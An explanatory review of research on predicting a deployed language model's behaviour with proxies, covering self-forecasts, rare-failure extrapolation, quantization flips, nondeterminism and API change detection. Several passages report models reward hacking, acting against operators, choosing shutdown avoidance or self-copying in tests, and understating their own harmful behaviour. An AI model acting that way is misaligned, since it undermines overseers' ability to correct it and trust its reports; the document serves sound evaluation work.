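If a model could accurately predict its own behaviour, a tester could ask it instead of running a proxy. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) compared 15 ways of predicting behaviour on nine evaluations, whose topics included sycophancy, discrimination, lying under pressure, reward hacking and misconduct by agents. They tested six smaller models along with Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, the last three both with and without reasoning.

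Each evaluation had several conditions. For sycophancy, each condition was an academic subject, and the researchers predicted how often the model would abandon a correct answer in that subject when the user objected. They correlated predicted and measured rates across conditions, so these results also concern rates, not single prompts.

| Basis of the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's forecast of itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
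| Its forecast for AI assistants in general, from the same description | 0.16 |
| Its forecast of itself after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Its forecast for AI agents in general after seeing the questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' forecasts of themselves after seeing the questions, averaged | 0.35 |
| The model's measured behaviour on newly generated scenarios | 0.14 |
| Other models' measured behaviour on the real test, averaged | 0.53 |

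Models did not forecast their own behaviour better than other models did. Once they had seen the questions, their forecasts had a correlation of 0.27 with their own behaviour and 0.25 with other models' behaviour. Frontier models showed no clear improvement in self-knowledge over the smaller ones, though the data could not rule out a small one. Models also predicted lower rates of harmful behaviour when asked about "you" instead of AI agents in general. The reduction was 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1 when they had only a description.

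Asking a sibling what the production model would do is therefore unlikely to help much, but running the sibling on the test might. Blandfort and Pawar suggest using a measured near-peer when direct measurement is impossible. Their 0.53 comes from averaging over several models, which removes some of each model's peculiarities, so a single sibling could do worse. They did not test whether siblings predict each other better than unrelated models do.

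The value of other models' behaviour depended heavily on the evaluation. Its correlation with the target's behaviour was 0.89 for reward hacking and 0.67 for sycophancy, but −0.09 on one of two tests of agents that had to follow a policy. To estimate how much of the behaviour was specific to each model, the researchers computed

1 − (r_pool / c)²,

where r_pool is the correlation with other models' average behaviour and c is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows. This share was about 0.10 for reward hacking and reached about 0.97 on the policy tests. A proxy for an agent's policy violations would need to share whatever makes the production model different from its peers.

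For most of the behaviours, using the right prompts mattered more than using the right model. When the production model served as its own proxy, but on generated scenarios instead of the real test, the correlation was only 0.14. Other models on the real test gave much higher correlations. The exception was agentic misalignment, where a model acts against its operator's interests. For that behaviour, the new scenarios reached 0.56 and other models only 0.30.

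### When the behaviour is rare

Suppose the production model misbehaves on 1 prompt in 1,000. A proxy that never misbehaves agrees with it on 99.9% of prompts but misses every case that matters, so its recall is 0%. Its precision is undefined because it never predicts misbehaviour.

A useful proxy can have lower agreement than a useless one. If the production model misbehaves on 100 of 100,000 prompts, and a second proxy flags 60 of those and 300 harmless ones, the two disagree on 340 prompts and agreement falls to 99.66%. But the proxy's recall is 60% and its precision is 60/360, or about 17%. A tester could run the production model on only the 360 flagged prompts and still find most of the failures. Recall and precision therefore measure this proxy's value better than agreement does.

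How useful a proxy can be also depends on why the behaviour is rare. If one prompt in 1,000 always causes it, a proxy could in principle pick out that prompt. This isn't possible when every prompt causes the behaviour on 0.1% of runs, because all prompts are equally likely to cause it.

Testers who can sample from the production model have an alternative that needs no proxy. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate the probability p that each test prompt produces the behaviour, then extrapolate to a much larger number of prompts. They convert each probability to a score,

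ψ = −log(−log p),

and use a result from the statistics of extreme values. For many distributions, the logarithm of the share of prompts that score above ψ is close to a straight line, aψ + b, once ψ is large enough. They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. The score that only one prompt in n exceeds is then

ψ(n) = −(log n + b) / a.

Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −log p by the same factor. Suppose the top 1% of prompts each produce the behaviour with a probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and the top 0.1% with a probability of at least 10⁻⁴. Then −log₁₀ p has shrunk from 6 to 4, a factor of two-thirds. Two more tenfold increases shrink it to 2.67 and then 1.78, so the worst of 100,000 prompts should produce the behaviour on about 1.7% of runs.

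Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models. In one experiment, they gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet many different system prompts and asked multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. They used 100 to 1,000 system prompts to forecast the highest probability of a misaligned choice among 10,000 to 90,000. The average error was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for a simpler method that assumed the scores followed a bell curve. The error was larger, at 0.14, in the cases where a developer most needs a forecast, which are those where no tested system prompt had made the misaligned choice more likely than not.

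In another experiment, on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, forecasts for 90,000 prompts based on 900 were within a factor of ten of the true highest probability 86% of the time. That is precise enough to distinguish a one-in-a-million risk from a one-in-a-hundred one, but not to determine an exact failure rate.

Many small probabilities can also add up. Jones and colleagues calculate the chance of at least one failure in n prompts as

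1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_n).

If each of 100,000 prompts has a probability of only 1 in 100,000, this chance is about 63%, although no single prompt looks dangerous.

The method assumes that the test prompts come from the same distribution as the prompts in deployment, and the experiments extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000. It forecasts how bad the worst prompt will be but does not identify that prompt. A proxy with good recall could help find it, but the prompts the proxy flags are not a random sample. An extrapolation fitted to them would overstate the risk unless the tester corrected for how the proxy selected them.

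## Deployed systems, and how to test a proxy against one

Researchers usually compare a small model with a large one by giving both the same text and comparing their outputs. A deployed product also includes the system its provider has built around the model, which affects the replies users get. A proxy that accurately predicts the model's outputs can therefore still be a poor predictor of the product's replies.

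### What the provider adds to the model

| Part of the system | Effect on the reply | Can a proxy copy it? |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | sets the model's role and rules | yes, if the tester knows the text |
| Tools, such as web search | add text from outside the model | yes for the tester's own tools, only roughly for the provider's |
| Sampling settings | control how random the choice of tokens is | yes, if the provider discloses them |
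| Reasoning budget | limits how long the model reasons | yes in tokens, though a smaller model may need more of them |
| Filters | block prompts or replace replies | only if the tester can run the same filter |
| Numerical precision | changes the rounding in every calculation | yes, if known, but the rounding errors will differ |
| Routing | sends tokens to different experts, or prompts to different models | only with the same router and experts |
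| Updates | change any of the other parts, sometimes without notice | no, the tester has to detect them |

Even a part of the deployed system that the tester can copy may affect the two models differently. When Chlenski and colleagues deleted the same sentence from two models' prompts, the resulting shifts in log-odds were typically only moderately related. Tool outputs are easier to control. Until the two models search for different things, a tester can record what each search returned to the production model and give the proxy the same text.

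A proxy that matches the production model on every prompt will still miss refusals caused by a separate filter. If the model refuses 6% of prompts and the filter blocks another 4%, the proxy will predict only 60% of the refusals users see. The tester has to decide whether to predict the model or the whole system. To predict the whole system, adding a separate classifier trained on blocked prompts may help more than improving the proxy.

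Routing can also make replies less predictable. In a mixture-of-experts model, two experts may have nearly equal scores for a token, so a small rounding difference can change which one processes it. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, add that some providers might switch to lighter models at busy times or serve different versions for different kinds of query. They also describe three incidents in 2025 when X users received a version of xAI's Grok with an altered system prompt. The explanations were rogue employees in two cases and a bad update in the third.

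### What outsiders can find out about a closed model

Choosing a proxy with the same layer structure as the production model requires knowing that structure, and outsiders usually don't know it for closed models. They have had more success finding the width, which is the number of entries, d, in the final hidden state. Every token score is a dot product with that state, so the lists of scores for different prompts have at most d independent directions, and counting those directions reveals d. Chauvin and colleagues cite two papers from 2024 that used log-probabilities to recover this kind of information. The scores don't reveal the number of layers in a comparable way, so an outsider can't deliberately choose a proxy of equal depth unless the provider publishes the depth.

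Many interfaces don't return log-probabilities either. Chauvin and colleagues sent requests to 710 working endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers' models, and 164 of them (23%) returned log-probabilities, for between 5 and 20 tokens. The Claude and GPT-5 families provide none.

Without log-probabilities, a tester has to estimate the chance of each answer by repeating the prompt. Twenty runs that all end in "yes" are still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a 14% chance of "no". The log-odds of "yes" could be anything above about 1.8, so the correlation between the two models' log-odds is hard to measure on prompts where the deployed model is confident. The tester can still compare answers and refusal rates.

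### Copies that differ only in precision

A quantized copy of the production model has the same layers, width and training, and its weights differ only by rounding. It should therefore be a better proxy than any independently trained model, so its error is a rough lower bound on the error to expect from one.

Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, tested six quantization methods on seven benchmarks. Accuracy usually changed by no more than two percentage points, but up to 13.6% of answers "flipped", changing from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Only one method, which stored the weights in 8 bits and left the activations at 16, caused almost no flips. On GSM8K, which requires reasoning through arithmetic problems, two other methods flipped 12% to 30% of answers.

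The table shows how often one 4-bit method changed answers on MMLU.

| Model | Right answers that changed | Wrong answers that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B chat | 12.8% | 19.9% |
| Llama 2 13B chat | 8.7% | 16.9% |
| Llama 2 70B chat | 5.0% | 13.2% |
| Yi 6B chat | 10.3% | 23.9% |
| Yi 34B chat | 6.0% | 19.4% |

Dutta and colleagues explain this by the gap in probability between a model's two most probable answers. For Llama 2 70B on MMLU, the gap averaged 0.76 when the answer was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. Rounding acts like a small random disturbance, which is more likely to change the model's answer when the gap is small.

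This also explains how accuracy can stay almost the same. Suppose the 70B model answers 60% of a test correctly. At the rates in the table, 3.0% of all answers change from right to wrong, and 5.3% change from one wrong answer to a different answer. If half of those 5.3% become right, accuracy falls by only about 0.4 points, although 5.6% of all answers have switched between right and wrong. The column of wrong answers matters most for predicting the model's mistakes, and even this near-copy often differed from the original in that column.

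Removing layers had a similar effect. As Dutta and colleagues dropped more of the last layers of Llama 2 13B, the number of flips rose almost linearly, even while accuracy held up. But flips also rose steadily when they kept every layer and deleted individual weights, so keeping the layer structure did not preserve the answers. The experiment can't separate the effect of losing depth from that of losing weights.

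*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) finds that the share of top choices that change between two models is close to the average total variation distance between their probabilities, which gives a simple rule for estimating how many answers will change. The median ratio of the two quantities stayed between 1.01 and 1.11 over a wide range of temperatures. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) describes the evidence for this rule as covering 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 models.

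In speculative decoding, the same distance is one minus the acceptance rate, so a compressed copy with an acceptance rate of 97% should pick a different top token from the original about 3% of the time. The rule works because compression disturbs the token scores much as random noise would. An independently trained proxy differs more systematically from the production model, so we have no reason to expect the rule to hold for it.

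Quantization can also change a model's scores without changing its answers. In *Before the Flip*, Saha, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026) quantized a visual question-answering model to 4 bits, and only 265 of its 9,000 answers changed. But its yes/no scores could still move towards those it gave when an average image replaced the real one, which suggests that it relied less on the picture. In *The Illusion of Equivalency*, Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026) tested four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters at precisions from 8 bits down to 2, and found that behaviour usually shifted even when accuracy and perplexity did not.

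### The same model, run twice

Even an unmodified model may not reproduce its own replies. At temperature zero, a model always picks its most probable token, so repeated runs should be identical. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines gave Qwen3 235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at this setting and got 80 different replies. The most common reply appeared 78 times.

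All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 continued by placing Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City". No reply made up more than 7.8% of the sample, so the chance that two runs match word for word is at most 7.8%. But two runs would name the birthplace in the same way about 98% of the time. The noise ceiling for this model is therefore much lower when the proxy has to predict the exact wording of a reply than when it has to predict a fact like the birthplace.

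The differences come from rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can change the result:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1.

A server processes requests from many users together in a batch, and the batch size affects the order in which the server adds numbers. Two identical requests can therefore produce slightly different token scores if they are processed in batches of different sizes. If the two leading tokens are almost tied, this can change which one ranks first, and the model then predicts every later token from different preceding text.

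When Thinking Machines made the order of addition independent of batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical. The change also slowed the server. In a separate speed test with Qwen3 8B, generating 1,000 short replies took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that SGLang's normal mode produced up to 18 different outputs in a set of 50 trials, while its deterministic mode produced only one per set.

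The effect is much larger for models that reason at length. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four models at temperature zero with 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. On the 2024 AIME problems, the accuracy of R1-Distill-Qwen 7B had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 combinations, or nearly three of the 30 problems, compared with 1.71 points for the ordinary Qwen 2.5 7B assistant. The standard deviation of reply length was about 9,200 tokens for R1-Distill-Qwen and 210 for the ordinary assistant.

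These two models have the same layers and width, so layer structure cannot explain the difference in noise. The reasoning model writes much longer replies, so there are more chances for a near-tie to change the outcome. Yuan and colleagues also allowed it up to 32,768 tokens, compared with 2,048 for the other model. With 32-bit calculations, each model's accuracy was the same in all 12 settings.

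Thinking Machines disagrees with Yuan and colleagues on part of the explanation. Yuan and colleagues attribute the changing order of addition to how a processor schedules parallel work. Thinking Machines argues that the calculations in a normal run are repeatable for a given batch, and that the main cause is the changing load on the server. A tester can't control scheduling or load on someone else's server, but can run the proxy in a deterministic mode so that all remaining noise comes from the production model.

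This noise should not count against a proxy or a quantized copy. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) describes a study by Blagojevich and Sunderland that reports the effect of quantization as the flips beyond those caused by restarts, batch changes and different serving software. The same subtraction would make sense for a proxy. If the production model's answers differ between runs on 4% of prompts and differ from the proxy's on 10%, only about 6 points are clearly due to the proxy.

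### Checking that the model has not changed

A comparison also goes out of date when the provider changes the model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test that needs only text replies. The tester collects about ten replies to each of 25 prompts from an interface, and as many from a reference model. For each prompt, the test estimates

D = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2·E[k(a, b)],

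where a and a′ are replies from the interface, b and b′ are replies from the reference, E is the average, and k counts the positions at which two replies have the same token. If both sources have the same distribution, replies from different sources match as often as replies from one source, and D is zero. To decide whether an observed D is too large to be chance, the tester can compare it with values from pairs of samples that both come from the reference.

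In simulations, the test detected changes such as quantization and watermarking with a median success rate of 77.4%. Gao and colleagues then applied it to 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 differed from the weights Meta had published. One of them, Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B, was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. All of Together.ai's endpoints passed, and the paper discloses that Liang is a co-founder of that company.

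Gao and colleagues also used the test to compare 13 models with each other on short continuations of Wikipedia passages. It distinguished most pairs in every trial, but was less reliable on the Llama models. It separated Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) from Llama 3.1 70B (80 layers) in 75% of trials, and Llama 3 8B from Llama 3.1 8B, which have the same layers and width, in 76%. On this task, two models with the same layer structure were no harder to tell apart than two models of the same generation with different numbers of layers. More generally, models from the same family tended to write more similar text than models of the same size. Gao and colleagues attribute this to training data.

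If an interface returns log-probabilities, monitoring can be much cheaper. Chauvin and colleagues send the single letter "x" repeatedly and record the log-probabilities for the first token of the reply. They average these for each token and compare two periods by

S = (1/n) Σ_i |ā_i(before) − ā_i(after)|,

where ā_i is the average log-probability of token i and n is the number of tokens that appeared. In tests on open models, this could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly monitoring at GPT-4.1's prices would cost about $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for the test by Gao and colleagues.

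Over more than four months, they monitored 189 endpoints and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. That is an average of 0.86 changes per endpoint per year, a rate at which an endpoint would have about a one-in-five chance of changing within three months. But the rate ranged from 2.2 a year at Fireworks to zero at OpenAI, whose 19 endpoints they observed for a combined 6.9 years. No provider confirmed the nature of a change, and the method can't distinguish a new model from new server software.

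*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) presents a method for detecting changes to a model when its API doesn't return log-probabilities. The method searches for prompts on which tiny changes to the model greatly alter its output, then monitors the output on those prompts. It matched the accuracy of methods that use log-probabilities, at a thirtieth of the cost of the next best text-only method.

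Passing such a test does not guarantee that users always get the same model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that a dishonest provider could recognise unusual test prompts and send only those to the genuine model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which examines resellers of well-known models, notes that the test by Gao and colleagues covers only the samples it uses. *Silent Updates* (2026) points out that published documentation may describe a different model from the one users receive, so it cannot replace testing.

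### A procedure for testing a proxy

The procedure below is assembled from the studies cited, with some standard statistical practice added. None of them carried out all of it.

1. Fix the behaviour to predict, and how to judge it, before running either model.
2. Draw the prompts from real use.
3. Run the production system several times on each prompt, at different hours.
4. Calibrate the proxy on half of the prompts and test it on the other half.
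5. Compare it with a rule that always predicts the majority answer, a classifier that sees only the prompt, and an equally able model with a different layer topology.
6. Report the results separately for each type of prompt.
7. Mark the prompts on which the proxy should give no prediction.
8. Repeat the test after each update.

Real prompts matter because, in most of Blandfort and Pawar's evaluations, even a production model's own behaviour on generated scenarios poorly predicted its behaviour on the actual test. The tester should keep near-identical prompts in the same half of the data, so that the proxy isn't calibrated on prompts almost identical to those used to test it.

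Five runs per prompt are often enough to identify the more likely outcome. If the production model refuses a prompt on 80% of runs, at least three of five runs will be refusals 94% of the time. Agreement between separate runs also gives the noise ceiling. Yuan and colleagues recommend several sampled runs with error bars, and more runs when the test set is small.

Comparing the proxy with the majority rule and the classifier shows whether it is worth running. Suppose 70% of real prompts get a normal answer, so the majority rule is right that often. The proxy is right on 84%, and a classifier trained on the prompts in the first half is right on 83%. The proxy beats the majority rule by 14 points but adds almost nothing over the classifier.

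The model with a different topology shows whether layer structure contributes anything. It should match the proxy in ability, post-training and, as far as possible, training data. Suppose a same-depth proxy is right on 840 of 1,000 test prompts and the control model on 830. If only the proxy is right on 60 prompts and only the control on 50, the proxy leads by 10 prompts. The standard error of that lead is

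√(60 + 50) ≈ 10.5 prompts,

so the lead could easily be chance. To detect a true advantage of one percentage point with 80% probability, the tester would need about 8,600 prompts if the two models differed this often. Without such a control, a score of 84% might reflect ability or shared training instead of the layers. The comparison requires a production model whose topology is known. For a closed model, the tester can still select the proxy that predicts best, but can't tell whether it does so because of its layers.

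A mediocre proxy can still be useful if the tester withholds its least certain predictions. Suppose it makes 160 errors on 1,000 prompts, and 100 of them fall among the 300 prompts on which it is least certain. The error rate on the other 700 is then about 9%, and the tester can send the 300 uncertain prompts to the production model. But the proxy's confidence may not reliably show which predictions are wrong, so the rule for withholding them also needs testing on the second half of the prompts. *One Model, Two Precisions* studies another possible signal: whether two copies of a small model at different precisions give the same answer. The paper uses this signal to find the small model's own mistakes, so a tester would have to check whether the signal also helps to predict another model.

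### How many prompts the test needs

A perfect result on a small test leaves room for many errors. Suppose the proxy and the production model agree on all 300 test prompts. If they truly disagree on a share p of prompts, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1.0%.

The true rate of disagreement could therefore still be about one prompt in 100. Ruling out a rate above one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 prompts without a disagreement. With three disagreements in 300 prompts, the observed rate is 1%, but the true rate could be as high as about 2.6%.

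The same calculation applies to each type of prompt. If 30 of the 300 prompts ask for medical advice and the models agree on all 30, the disagreement rate on medical questions could still be as high as 9.5%. If a behaviour occurs on one prompt in 1,000, there is a 74% chance that the 300 prompts contain no example of it, in which case the test can't measure the proxy's recall.

The calculation assumes that the prompts are independent draws from real use. Three hundred variations on ten templates provide much less evidence than 300 independent prompts, and so do ten runs on each of 30 prompts. The extra runs give a more precise estimate of the production model's behaviour on those 30 prompts, but they don't show how well the proxy will do on other prompts.
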